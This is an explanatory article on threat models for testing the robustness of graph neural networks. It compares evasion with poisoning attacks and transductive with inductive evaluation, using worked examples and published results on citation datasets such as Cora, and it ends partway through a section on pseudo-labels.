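# Evasion, inductive and black-box threat models for evaluating the robustness of graph neural networks

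## What is a graph neural network, and what does an attack on one consist of?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from a graph, meaning a set of items (the nodes) and the links between pairs of them. The nodes might be accounts on a social platform and the links friendships, or the nodes atoms and the links chemical bonds. Each node also has features, a row of numbers describing that node alone. A GNN combines each node's row with those of its neighbours, whereas a conventional classifier would use only the node's own row. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes GNNs as the default type of model for relational data, used for recommendation, drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, among other things. In fraud detection, at least, some of the people in the graph would benefit from being misclassified.

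Most work on attacks concerns node classification, the task of predicting the classes of the remaining nodes in a graph when the classes of a few are known. The usual example is a citation network such as the Cora dataset, in which the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the links are 5,429 citations. Each paper has 1,433 features that record which words it contains, and belongs to one of seven subject classes. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), on the labels of only 20 papers per class and tested it on 1,000 others. The links make this feasible because papers mostly cite papers on their own subject, so a paper's neighbours are evidence about its class even where its own words are ambiguous. This tendency of linked nodes to resemble one another, in features or in class,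 is called homophily.

### How the model computes a prediction

A GNN works in rounds. Write $h_v^{(k)}$ for the vector that represents node $v$ after round $k$, and let $h_v^{(0)}$ be the node's feature row. One round, in a version from Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, is

$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\Big(W^{(k)} \cdot \mathrm{mean}\big(\{h_v^{(k-1)}\} \cup \{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big)\Big)$$

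Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$. The model averages the current vectors of $v$ and its neighbours entry by entry. It then multiplies the average by $W^{(k)}$, a matrix learned in training, and applies a fixed function $\sigma$ to each entry, commonly one that turns negative values into zero. After the last round, it converts each node's vector into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Kipf and Welling's rule is nearly the same, but it scales each neighbour's contribution according to how many links each of the two nodes has.

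In the second round, each neighbour's vector already includes information from its own neighbours, so a two-round model's prediction for a paper depends only on papers up to two citations away. A trained model can run on a graph of any size or shape because every node shares the same matrices and an average does not depend on the order of the neighbours.

Training adjusts the matrices until the predictions fit the labelled nodes as well as they can. The resulting numbers are the model's parameters, written $\theta$, and the trained model is written $f_\theta$. Because $f_\theta$ takes the graph itself as input, including its links, someone who can alter the links can alter the input.

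A simple example is a model with one feature per node, a single round, no matrix and no $\sigma$. It averages a node's feature with those of its neighbours and predicts class A if the result is above zero and class B otherwise. If a node has feature 0.2 and its two neighbours have features 0.6 and 0.4, the average is (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.4, so the model predicts A. The node's own feature would also give A, but by a smaller margin. The neighbours' features are positive too, and together they carry two thirds of the weight. To change the prediction to B, an attacker has to bring the sum of the features from 1.2 down to zero or below, which is possible without altering the node itself.

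### The attack as an optimisation problem

Research on attacking graph neural networks began with two papers in 2018. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) attacked the GCN and two other models on citation and blog networks. The paper won the best research paper award at KDD, a leading data science conference, from around 1,000 submissions, according to the winners' university, TUM (*Best Paper Award at KDD 2018*, 2018). In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) used credit scoring as a motivating example. A user with many high-credit contacts may look creditworthy to a model that uses links, and a criminal can add such contacts easily. Dai and colleagues describe the two projects as parallel, while Zügner and colleagues say theirs was first.

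Researchers already knew that tiny changes to an image could fool an image classifier, but Zügner and colleagues saw reasons why attacks on graphs might or might not work. A prediction based jointly on many nodes might be harder to disturb than one based on a single item, but the effects of changing one node also spread to the nodes around it, which could make attacks easier.

The attacker's problem has the same general form in nearly all of this literature. Let $G$ be the original graph and $G'$ the changed one, $T$ the set of target nodes (those whose predictions the attacker wants to change), and $y_v$ the true class of node $v$. The trained GNN under attack is the victim model. The attacker looks for

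$$\max_{G'} \sum_{v \in T} \mathbb{1}\big[f_\theta(G')_v \neq y_v\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(G, G') \le \Delta$$

Among all graphs that differ from the original by at most $\Delta$, the attacker chooses the one on which the model misclassifies the most target nodes. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement inside holds and 0 otherwise, $d$ measures the size of the change, and $\Delta$ is the budget. For Zügner and colleagues, $d$ is the number of feature entries changed plus the number of links added or removed. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) sets separate budgets for links and features, and its formula counts changed predictions instead of wrong ones. The two counts can differ on nodes that the model misclassified from the start. For example, an attack that happens to correct such a node adds to the count of changed predictions but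 not to the count of wrong ones.

Besides making the attack realistic, the budget is meant to keep the node's true class unchanged. An attacker with no limit could rewrite a paper's words and citations until it really was a paper on another subject, and a model that then changed its answer would be right to do so. Dai and colleagues explicitly require that the changed graph keep the node's true class. Nobody has a perfect classifier to check this on real data, so they use a proxy, allowing only a few changes, all close to the target. Whether a given budget preserves the true class is a judgement, and papers differ widely on it.

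Unlike an attack on an image, an attack on a graph neural network can change the prediction for a target node without changing the target itself. Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target from the *attacker nodes*, which the attacker controls. In their example, a fraudster hijacks some accounts to change the prediction for another account that he does not control.

Links in a graph are either present or absent, so an attacker cannot change them by small amounts and follow the gradient of the model's error, as one does with pixels. The Cora citation graph has about 3.7 million pairs of papers that an attacker could link or unlink, and about 6.7 trillion ways to choose two of these changes. Trying every combination is therefore infeasible if the attacker can make more than a few changes.

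Zügner and colleagues therefore made the changes one at a time. At each step they scored every permitted change and carried out the best, until the budget ran out. The score was the gap between the log-probability of the most probable wrong class and that of the original class. They did not use the number of wrong predictions because it usually stays the same after any single change. In the small example, that number stays at zero until the average has fallen from 0.4 to zero, whereas the average changes at each step. This shortcut does not guarantee the best attack available within the budget.

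### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly when nobody has interfered with the graph. Robust accuracy, listed as "adversarial accuracy" in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021), is the share it classifies correctly under attack. It depends on the attack and the budget. Under one of that paper's attacks, accuracy fell to 60% only at a budget of 1 on the paper's scale, but with a better search method it fell below 60% at a budget between 0.25 and 0.5. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the accuracy the model would keep against the best possible attacker.

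When the attacker's budget is very small, one can try every permitted change and find the lowest accuracy any attack could produce. Dai and colleagues let the attacker delete one link within two steps of the target, treating each of Cora's 1,000 test papers as a separate attack on a fresh copy of the graph. Their attacks reduced the GCN's accuracy from 81.0% to between 71.2% and 71.3%, within about half a point of the 70.7% found by trying every permitted deletion. Removing one well-chosen citation was therefore enough to make the model misclassify roughly one in eight of the papers it had classified correctly. Two changes would have brought accuracy to 60% or lower, but Dai and colleagues considered that too large an intervention because the average paper has only about four links.

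Recent figures for a single change are higher. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran six published attacks on Cora with a budget of one change against a GCN whose parameters stayed fixed, and between 26% and 32% of the target nodes ended up misclassified. A crude baseline that picks links from the nodes' features and degrees (their numbers of links) reached 13%. These results are only loosely comparable with those of Dai and colleagues. The 2026 attacks could add links as well as delete them, which gave them many more possible changes. The targets were 50 nodes that the model had classified correctly, including ten chosen because the model's predictions for them were least confident. For the same damage, a misclassification rate over nodes that were all correct beforehand will also look worse than a drop in accuracy over a whole test set.

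The most dramatic early result came from Zügner and colleagues, whose attack cut the share of target nodes that a GCN classified correctly from 90% to 1% on a version of Cora with 2,810 papers. The budget explains part of the drop. It allowed as many changes as the target had links, plus two, so the attacker could cut all the links of a three-link paper and add two misleading ones. The model was also trained on the altered graph. But the budget doesn't explain all of the drop, because adding links at random to papers of other classes under the same budget left 61% correct. When the attacker could change only five of the target's neighbours and not the target itself, 67% stayed correct.

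### Three choices behind every figure

These numbers come from different conditions. A threat model records these conditions, which are what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Besides the budget, anyone who evaluates a GNN has to decide three things.

Threat models differ first in when the attack happens. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after training, when the parameters $\theta$ are already fixed. In a poisoning attack, the change comes before training, so $\theta$ depends on the changed graph $G'$. Threat models also differ in whether the test nodes are present during training. In the transductive setting, the test nodes and their links, but not their labels, are part of the training graph, as they were for Kipf and Welling. In the inductive setting, they appear only after training, like new accounts on a platform. Finally, the attacker may know everything about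 the victim model (white-box), nothing about its architecture, parameters or defences (black-box), or something in between. Access to the graph data and to the model's outputs is specified separately.

The two founding papers both classified nodes in the transductive setting, but Dai and colleagues attacked a fixed classifier, whereas Zügner and colleagues considered a fixed model unrealistic in that setting and reported mainly poisoning results. Later papers combined the settings in different ways, often without saying so clearly, and their results were hard to compare. In 2021 Zheng and colleagues built the Graph Robustness Benchmark around the combination of evasion, inductive and black-box settings, arguing that the usual real case is a trained model whose details are hidden and which is applied to new nodes. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*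 (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) adopted the same three settings. The combination has not become universal, and in 2026 Ngo and colleagues still worked in the transductive setting and measured both poisoning and evasion.

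## What is an evasion attack, and why evaluate it instead of poisoning?

The Graph Robustness Benchmark evaluates only evasion attacks, which leave the trained model unchanged, and not poisoning attacks, which alter its training data. This was unusual in 2021. The survey *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018) classed most existing attacks as poisoning, and Zheng and colleagues did the same for ten of the twelve attacks in their own overview. One of those ten, by Dai and colleagues, left the classifier fixed and was therefore an evasion attack, so the labels in this literature need checking.

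### A training problem inside the attack problem

Let $L_{\text{train}}$ be the training loss, a number that gets smaller as the model's predictions fit the labelled nodes better. In an evasion attack, training happens once, on a graph $G_{\text{train}}$ that the attacker has not touched, and produces the parameters $\theta^*$. The attacker then looks for

$$\max_{G'} \sum_{v \in T} \mathbb{1}\big[f_{\theta^*}(G')_v \neq y_v\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(G, G') \le \Delta, \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G_{\text{train}})\big)$$

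The last part defines $\theta^*$ as the parameters with the lowest training loss. The attacker cannot affect $\theta^*$, so it is a constant in the attack. Chen and colleagues write the attack in the same way, except that they minimise a loss function instead of counting wrong predictions.

In a poisoning attack, the changed graph is also the training graph:

$$\max_{G'} \sum_{v \in T} \mathbb{1}\big[f_{\theta^*(G')}(G')_v \neq y_v\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(G, G') \le \Delta, \qquad \theta^*(G') = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big)$$

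In a poisoning attack, the model's parameters depend on the attacker's choice, so each candidate graph has its own trained model. In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) call this a bilevel problem, meaning an optimisation problem that contains another one, in this case training. They note that even the simplest bilevel problems, with linear objectives at both levels, are NP-hard, so no known method solves all of them efficiently.

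Evasion attacks take much less computation than poisoning attacks. An evasion attacker can score a candidate change by running the trained model once, while scoring it exactly in a poisoning attack requires training a model. If training took one second, scoring each of the 3.7 million possible single-link changes to Cora would take about 43 days, and an attacker who makes changes one at a time would have to repeat this for every change. Poisoning attacks therefore rely on approximations. Mettack, which Zügner and Günnemann published in 2019, differentiates through the training process to estimate how each link affects the trained model.

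In the small example from the previous section, the features of the target and its two neighbours add up to 1.2, and their average, 0.4, gives the prediction A. If an attacker links the target to a node with feature −2.0, the average becomes (1.2 − 2.0) / 4 = −0.2, and the prediction flips to B. This is an evasion attack with a budget of one link, because the attacker adds one link to the graph and leaves the trained model unchanged.

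If the link had been there before training, the outcome would depend on what the model learned from it. The example model has nothing to learn, so suppose that training sets its threshold halfway between the averages of two labelled nodes, the target (class A, average 0.4) and a class B node (average −0.4). On clean data the threshold is zero, as before. With the extra link in the training data, the target's average falls to −0.2 and the threshold falls to (−0.2 − 0.4) / 2 = −0.3. The target is above the new threshold, so the model still predicts A and the attack fails. But another class B node, with an average of −0.25, was classified correctly before and is now misclassified as A.

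If the target had been unlabelled and the new link had touched no labelled node, the threshold would have stayed at zero and the target would have flipped, just as in the evasion attack. So the same link can do more, less or different damage once the model trains on the graph that contains it, and a poisoning attacker has to predict which.

### The argument about unnoticeable changes

Zheng and colleagues chose evasion partly because they consider it the usual case in practice. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) adds that evasion is easier to carry out than poisoning. It is much easier for an attacker to have bots send friend requests to chosen Facebook users than to gain access to Facebook's training process.

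Their other reason concerns the budget. Researchers studying attacks took the idea of an unnoticeable change from work on images, where a person can look at a picture whose pixels have each been altered slightly and confirm that it still shows the same object. Nobody can check a graph with thousands of links by eye, so researchers designing poisoning attacks used a statistic instead. Zügner and colleagues, for instance, required the attack to preserve the degree distribution, that is, how many nodes have one link, how many have two, and so on.

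Zheng and colleagues object that such a comparison requires both the altered graph and the original. If the defender, meaning whoever trains and runs the model, has the original, they can train on it and the poisoned version never reaches the model. Without the original, the defender can't check whether the attacker kept the change within the limit. Either way, requiring the change to be unnoticeable serves no purpose.

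Even a defender who learned that the degree distribution was wrong would not know which links were false. Zheng and colleagues contrast this with GNNGuard, a defence that gives less weight to links between nodes with dissimilar features, and so needs only the altered graph. They conclude that researchers should define "unnoticeable" from the defender's point of view, not the attacker's.

Chen and colleagues add that the usual statistics capture little of what a graph means. Shuffling the features among the nodes while leaving every link in place would preserve the degree distribution, but papers on one subject would now cite papers on another at random. A loose limit also permits crude attacks, such as making medical papers cite linguistics papers in large numbers. Such an attack appears very effective against an undefended model, but a simple filter for dissimilar neighbours stops it. A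 researcher who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the filter was a strong defence, when it had only stopped a poorly designed attack.

Under evasion, the defender has a clean training graph to use as a reference. If linked papers in that graph nearly always share vocabulary, the defender can treat a new link between papers that share none as suspicious. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this does not perfectly define an unnoticeable change, but they recommend evasion over poisoning until someone finds a definition that does.

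### What the random-label experiment shows

Chen and colleagues are also concerned that if an attacker changes the training graph heavily, the labels may no longer fit the data. For example, the label "neural networks" would be wrong for a paper whose words and citations now come from genetics. Robustness measured after training on such data is hard to interpret, and they doubt that anyone would train on it in practice.

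They also argue that the defender might not notice the poisoning. They randomised the labels of a randomly chosen percentage of the nodes in Cora, then trained a two-layer GCN with 16 hidden units (the length of each node's vector between the two layers) for 1,000 passes over the data. Even when all the labels were random, the GCN reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training nodes by memorising their labels, since there was no pattern left to learn. They infer that a GNN can appear to train normally on a badly poisoned graph.

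The experiment does show that high training accuracy is no evidence of clean data. It is weaker support for evaluating evasion instead of poisoning, because Chen and colleagues randomised labels, whereas the attacks they were arguing about alter links and features. A defender can also set aside some labelled nodes and test on them. When all the labels are random, accuracy on those nodes will be no better than guessing, about one in seven on Cora, so the defender will know something is wrong. A moderate attack is harder to catch this way, because it lowers accuracy by a few points and a defender who has never trained on the clean graph doesn't know what the accuracy should have been.

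There is also evidence that random labels are an unusually favourable case for memorisation. *Memorization in Graph Neural Networks* (Jamadandi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more confident a GNN is in a node's label when the node is in its training set than when it is not, and counts the node as memorised if the gap exceeds 0.5. On synthetic graphs built from Cora's features, the share of memorised nodes fell as homophily rose, and reached zero when all links joined nodes of the same class. On real data, memorisation was also lower on homophilous citation networks such as Cora than on graphs whose linked nodes tend to differ in class. The paper's explanation is that when links predict the labels, the model can use the links to fit the labels without memorising.

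Randomising every label on Cora destroys this relation, because with seven classes only about one link in seven will then join nodes with the same label. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the GCN under the conditions in which GNNs memorise most, whereas an attacker who changes a few per cent of the links leaves most of the homophily intact. Their result applies to data so corrupted that the labels are meaningless, and does not carry over to the small budgets that most poisoning papers use.

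Jamadandi and colleagues also found a trait of memorised nodes that a defender could look for. For each node, they took the training nodes with the most similar features and computed the share that had a different label. On Cora this share averaged 0.80 for memorised nodes and 0.58 for the others. They were studying privacy, not attacks, but a defender could compute the same share without a clean copy of the graph and inspect the nodes where it is highest. The check would be more useful against false labels than against false links, because it does not use the links.

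### Defenders with some clean data

The dilemma of Zheng and colleagues assumes that a defender has the whole clean graph or none of it, but many defenders have part of it. Gosch and colleagues study the case where some nodes are known to be clean and an attacker may have altered the features of others. A common example is a small set of nodes labelled and checked by hand, alongside a much larger set that is unlabelled and unchecked. Such a defender can't escape the attack by training on the original graph, since only part of it is available, but still has the clean nodes as a reference.

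Gosch and colleagues' results suggest that this defender can do worse by training only on the checked part of the data than by training on all of it. They used a two-class version of the Cora-ML citation network with ten labelled papers per class, all of them clean, and let the attacker alter the features of a tenth of the unlabelled papers. They measured certified accuracy, which counts only correct predictions that provably stay the same under every permitted change. The baseline was an ordinary neural network that ignores links and trains only on the clean labelled papers. For small to intermediate changes, nearly all the GNNs had higher certified accuracy than this baseline, even though they also trained on the suspect unlabelled papers.

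To get such guarantees, they had to deal with the training problem inside the attack problem. They replaced the GNN with an idealised version that has infinitely wide layers. Training that network is equivalent to training a support vector machine, a classifier whose best parameters satisfy a known set of equations. Replacing the training step with these equations as constraints turns the two nested problems into one, which standard software can solve after some further relaxation. If the worst permitted change doesn't change the prediction, the prediction is certified.

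The method covers changes to features but not to links, and its number of binary variables grows with the number of labelled nodes. For real networks, which have finite width, its guarantee holds only with high probability. The method also becomes less precise as the permitted changes grow. But it answers the complaint that poisoning can't be studied rigorously, at least for changes to features.

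A limit on the attacker need not depend on what the defender would notice. Gosch and colleagues assume that the attacker controls a certain fraction of the nodes and can alter each one's features by a certain amount. These limits describe the attacker's means, so they make sense whether or not a clean copy of the graph exists. A fraudster who can afford only 50 fake accounts, for example, has the same limit under poisoning as under evasion. Zheng and colleagues adopt basic limits of this kind for their benchmark, such as a maximum number of changed links, and decline to build in more elaborate ones. Their argument rules out justifying a poisoning budget by what the defender would notice, but not by the attacker's resources.

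Another way out of the dilemma is to learn from other graphs. *Transferring Robustness for Graph Neural Network Against Poisoning Attacks* (2019) assumes that a poisoned graph is almost impossible to clean, so it trains a model on clean graphs from similar domains to give suspicious links less weight, then transfers that ability to the poisoned graph. The defender does this without ever having the clean version of that graph.

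### What happens when the model is retrained

The strongest practical objection to evaluating only evasion is that deployed models do not stay fixed. In the Facebook example, the bots' friend requests are an evasion attack on the current model, but once users accept them, the links are part of the graph. If the company later trains a new model on its graph without removing these links, they become poisoned training data. The attacker needs no access to the training process, because the company collects the altered data itself.

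In *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks* (2018), Wang, Cheng and colleagues were early to test whether an attack still works after the network is retrained. They state that companies retrain such networks periodically, but cite no evidence for it. They added fake papers to Cora, a citation network, with links and words chosen to make a GCN misclassify 100 randomly chosen test papers. With Kipf and Welling's way of weighting neighbours, accuracy on these papers fell from 81% to 3% when the model stayed fixed, and was 4% after the GCN was retrained on the graph with the fake papers in it. On Citeseer, another citation network, accuracy fell from 73% to 4% with the model fixed and was 8% after retraining.

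Retraining helped somewhat more when Wang and colleagues attacked one paper at a time with three fake ones. On Citeseer, it raised accuracy on the attacked papers from 9% to 20%, the largest overall recovery in their comparisons. They attribute the weaker effect of poisoning in this case to the genuine nodes and links, which still dominate the training data when there are only three fakes.

The attack on 100 papers had a generous budget. It added fake papers equal to 2.5% of the graph, with ten links each. On Cora, that is about 68 papers and 680 links, an eighth of the number of genuine citations. The fake papers also came with class labels, which an attacker who only registers accounts on a platform could not normally assign. The near-zero accuracies should therefore not be taken as typical. The comparison between the fixed and retrained models is still informative because both faced the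 same fake papers. The attack was almost as effective after retraining.

Researchers who prefer poisoning usually argue that it is more realistic or does more damage. *GANI* (2022), which describes an attack that adds fake nodes, calls poisoning more realistic but also more difficult, because the model is retrained. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) studies poisoning on the grounds that it does more harm than evasion. The realism claim contradicts Zheng and colleagues, and neither side offers data on how often companies retrain their models or how carefully they vet their training data. Measurements tend to show more harm from poisoning, but not always. For example, Ngo and colleagues found that the success rate of Zügner and colleagues' attack on Cora rose from about 27% under evasion to 33% under poisoning, averaged over four models with one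 change per target.

### What each setting measures

Wu, Chow and colleagues (2024) compared poisoning and evasion on the same altered graphs in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks with Graph Reduction*. They let several attacks change up to 5% of the links in a graph. For each attack, they trained one GCN on the altered graph (poisoning) and another on the clean graph (evasion), then tested both on the altered graph. The figures below match those they report elsewhere for Pubmed, a citation network on which the GCN reached 86.2% accuracy without an attack.

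| Attack | Accuracy when trained on the clean graph (evasion) | Accuracy when trained on the altered graph (poisoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Mettack | 86.7% | 78.1% |
| GraD | 85.9% | 77.4% |
| PGD | 81.4% | 81.3% |
| PRBCD | 82.7% | 83.4% |

Mettack lowered the model's accuracy by eight points when the model was trained on the altered graph (poisoning), but did not lower it when the model was trained on the original graph (evasion). GraD, an attack from 2023, showed the same pattern. The links these attacks add do damage by misleading training, and a model with good parameters can classify the altered graph about as well as the original. PGD, which follows the gradient of a fixed model's error, did the same damage in both settings. PRBCD, an attack from *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, did slightly more damage under evasion. So poisoning is not simply a more severe version of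 evasion, and Mettack would appear harmless in an evaluation that tested only evasion.

The same study shows why the distinction matters for defences. Wu and colleagues also removed some of the links in the altered graphs before training, which is usually done to save computing time. One such thinning method raised the GCN's accuracy on Pubmed under Mettack from 78.1% to 86.3%, about its level without an attack. Under PGD, the same method left accuracy at about 81%. Thinning had removed most of the false links from the training data in both cases, but the model still made its predictions on the full altered graph, where PGD's links remained. Tests against Mettack alone would have made thinning look like a general defence. Even against Mettack, thinning was not reliable, since another method lowered accuracy to 64.2%.

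Robust accuracy under evasion therefore describes one trained model when the attacker has changed only its input. Robust accuracy under poisoning describes a training procedure together with the models it produces, because the altered graph affects both the learned parameters and the predictions made with them. A poisoning figure alone does not separate these two effects. Isolating the effect on training would require training on the altered graph and testing on the original.

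Some attacks, such as label poisoning, are possible only during training. The attacker changes the labels of a few training nodes, and because a trained model does not take labels as input, an evasion test cannot reveal this weakness. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) notes that researchers have studied these attacks much less than changes to links. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants altered examples in the training data and later alters the test node as well, so that the model makes the mistake the attacker intended. Gosch and colleagues' certificates also cover backdoor attacks, but again only for changes to features.

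Evasion is better suited than poisoning to comparing many models fairly. All models start from the same clean training data, each attack needs only one trained model, and the defender has a reference for what normal data look like. Recent work on node classification still uses evasion. *EvA* (2025), for example, trains on a clean part of the graph and changes links only at test time. But the measured robustness applies to a model whose training data the attacker has not touched. If an organisation retrains every month on data from its own platform, the first model meets this condition, but later ones may not.

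## Why should the test nodes be absent during training?

Under evasion, the attacker leaves the training data alone, but the defender may have seen much of the test data before the attack, depending on how the experimenter divides the graph. In the usual transductive experiments on citation graphs, the training graph already contains the test papers and their citations, so the defender has the original citations when an attacker alters them. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler et al., 2023) showed that a defender in such an experiment can reach perfect robustness without learning anything about attacks.

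### What the training graph contains

Let a graph $G$ have $n$ nodes, of which the first $m$ have known labels. In the transductive setting, the defender trains on all of $G$ and the task is to complete the labelling. Leaving aside the few nodes that serve for validation, the unlabelled nodes are the test nodes, and the model's error without an attack is the number of them it gets wrong:

$$L_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta) = \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f_\theta(G)_i \neq y_i\big]$$

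In the inductive setting, the training graph contains neither the test nodes nor any link that touches them. After training, a larger graph $G^+$ appears, made up of $G$ and a set $I$ of new nodes with their links. The defender can't know in advance which nodes will arrive, so Gosch and colleagues treat $G^+$ as a random draw and define the error as an average over the possible draws:

$$L_{\text{ind}}(f_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{G^+}\Big[\sum_{i \in I} \mathbb{1}\big[f_\theta(G^+)_i \neq y_i\big]\Big]$$

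Chen and colleagues specify that the test graph includes the links between test nodes and training nodes as well as those among the test nodes. A new paper that cites ten old ones therefore brings ten links into the part of the graph the model trained on, and the model uses them like any others.

GNN research adopted the inductive setting largely because of GraphSAGE, which Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec introduced in 2017. Many earlier methods learned a separate vector for every node, so they had no vector for a node that was absent from training. GraphSAGE learns matrices that all nodes share, so it can process any node that has features and links. Kipf and Welling's GCN can do the same. "Transductive" and "inductive" therefore describe how an experimenter uses a model, and most GNNs can be tested either way.

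The inductive setting takes several forms. The definition above describes a growing graph, in which new nodes join and old ones stay as they were. Gosch and colleagues point out that the same formula covers an evolving graph, whose existing nodes and links also change over time, if the error is measured on the old nodes too. It also covers a graph unrelated to the first, as when a company trains a model on the accounts of one platform and applies it to another.

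Researchers also differ on whether the training graph may contain unlabelled nodes. Chen and colleagues describe a training graph of labelled training nodes, whereas Gosch and colleagues include many unlabelled nodes in theirs. Both setups are inductive because neither training graph contains test nodes.

### How to build an inductive split

Most public datasets come as one finished graph, so an evaluator has to simulate the arrival of new nodes by holding some back. For most of their datasets, Gosch and colleagues draw 20 nodes per class as labelled training nodes and another 20 per class for validation, which they use to decide when to stop training. They set aside a tenth of all nodes as the test set, keeping the classes in their usual proportions. The remaining nodes go into the training graph without labels.

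On a graph the size of Cora, with 2,708 papers and seven classes, the recipe gives roughly the following. (The actual counts are a little lower, since they keep only the largest connected part of each graph.)

| Stage | Papers in the graph | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 140 labelled and about 2,160 unlabelled | The model fits its parameters |
| Validation | The same, plus 140 validation papers | The evaluator decides when to stop training |
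| Test | The same, plus about 270 test papers | The attacker changes links, and the evaluator measures accuracy on the test papers |

In *EvA*, the training graph is a subset of the validation graph, which is a subset of the test graph, and the test graph is the whole dataset. In the transductive setup of Gosch and colleagues, all 2,708 papers are present at every stage, including about 2,430 test papers.

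In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh and colleagues use a tenth of the nodes each for training, validation and testing. They draw these at random instead of taking equal numbers from each class, because they consider this more realistic. The choice makes little difference to their results. Under the PRBCD attack at a budget of 5%, a GCN on the Cora-ML citation network kept 67.9% accuracy with equal numbers per class and 66.5% with random sampling. They also average over five different splits, since GNN results are known to vary with the split.

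A random split imitates the growth of a citation network imperfectly, because the held-out papers are no newer than the rest. The arXiv dataset, a much larger citation network, comes with a split by time, which Gosch and colleagues use unchanged. A model that does well on this split has handled papers newer than those it was trained on, including any drift in what researchers write about and cite.

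### A defender who keeps a copy of the graph

Return to the transductive setting. After training, an attacker replaces $G$ with a changed graph $G'$ within the budget, and the error under the worst such change is

$$L_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta) = \max_{G' : d(G, G') \le \Delta} \; \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f_\theta(G')_i \neq y_i\big]$$

Gosch and colleagues consider a defender who takes any trained GNN $f_\theta$ and stores the clean training graph $G$. Whenever a graph $G'$ arrives for classification, the defender discards it and runs the GNN on $G$ instead. The resulting classifier $\tilde f_\theta$ satisfies $\tilde f_\theta(G') = f_\theta(G)$ for every $G'$.

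Their first proposition follows immediately. On the clean graph the new model gives the same answers as the old one, so it makes the same number of errors. On a changed graph it also gives those answers, since it never looks at the changes. Hence

$$L_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta) = L_{\text{clean}}(\tilde f_\theta) = L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f_\theta)$$

A defender who stores a copy of the clean graph has perfect robustness, in the sense that no attack lowers accuracy, whatever its budget, and gives up no clean accuracy. With a stored copy, the GCN that Dai and colleagues attacked on Cora would have kept its clean accuracy of 81.0% even if they had deleted every link.

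The second proposition concerns adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the model during training so that it learns to withstand attacks. Ideally, this would produce the model with the lowest possible $L_{\text{adv}}$, which is ordinarily very hard to find. Gosch and colleagues prove that using the stored copy gives this model if the defender has found the parameters $\theta^*$ with the lowest clean error and the attacker is free to leave the graph unchanged, as all the usual budgets allow.

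The proof takes three steps:

1. Leaving the graph alone is one of the attacker's options, so the worst attack does at least as much damage as no attack. For every $\theta$, then, $L_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta) \le L_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)$.
2. It follows that the lowest adversarial error any parameters can achieve is no lower than the lowest clean error.
3. By the first proposition, $\tilde f_{\theta^*}$ has an adversarial error exactly equal to that lowest clean error, so no parameters can do better.

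In the earlier example, one false link to a node with feature −2.0 flipped the target's prediction from A to B. A defender with a stored copy looks up the target, finds two neighbours instead of three, computes the original average of 0.4 and predicts A.

Now suppose a node with feature 0.3 arrives after training, and its only genuine link is to the target's neighbour with feature 0.6. The average is 0.45, so the prediction is A. The attacker then links the new node, like the target, to the node with feature −2.0. The average becomes (0.3 + 0.6 − 2.0) / 3 ≈ −0.37, and the prediction flips to B. The stored copy contains the two older nodes but not the new one, so the defender can't use it to tell which of the new node's links is false. If the defender swaps in the stored graph, the new node is missing and can't be classified.

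The defender could keep the new node and drop all its links, which would give 0.3 and the right answer. But doing this for every new node amounts to using a conventional classifier, which loses the information in genuine links. If the new node's own feature had been −0.1, the genuine average would have been (−0.1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.25, still A, whereas the feature alone would give B. So in the inductive setting, protecting against false links sacrifices some of the accuracy that genuine links provide, and a defence has to balance the two. In the formula, the obstacle is the average over draws of $G^+$, since a copy of one graph does not contain the graphs that have yet to appear.

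The proof shows that a lookup table would get a perfect score in a transductive evaluation. Even if nobody would publish one as a defence, this means the evaluation can't distinguish defences that recognise attacks from those that memorise answers. Gosch and colleagues also argue that robustness to attacks after training matters most where the data can change naturally, because an attacker can hide malicious changes only among genuine ones. If the graph never changes naturally, the defender can compute every prediction once, on the clean graph, and never run the model again.

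The argument resembles one that Zheng and colleagues make against poisoning, that a defender who has the original graph can simply train on it. In a transductive evasion experiment, the defender always has that graph. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that Zheng and colleagues had already raised the problem of memorized training data for attacks that add nodes.

### How pseudo-labels leak the clean graph

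Before 2023, researchers had tested adversarial training for GNNs only transductively. Gosch and colleagues list eight such papers, all of which evaluate attacks on nodes the model had seen during training. None of these defences stored the graph outright, but several used self-training, which has much the same effect.

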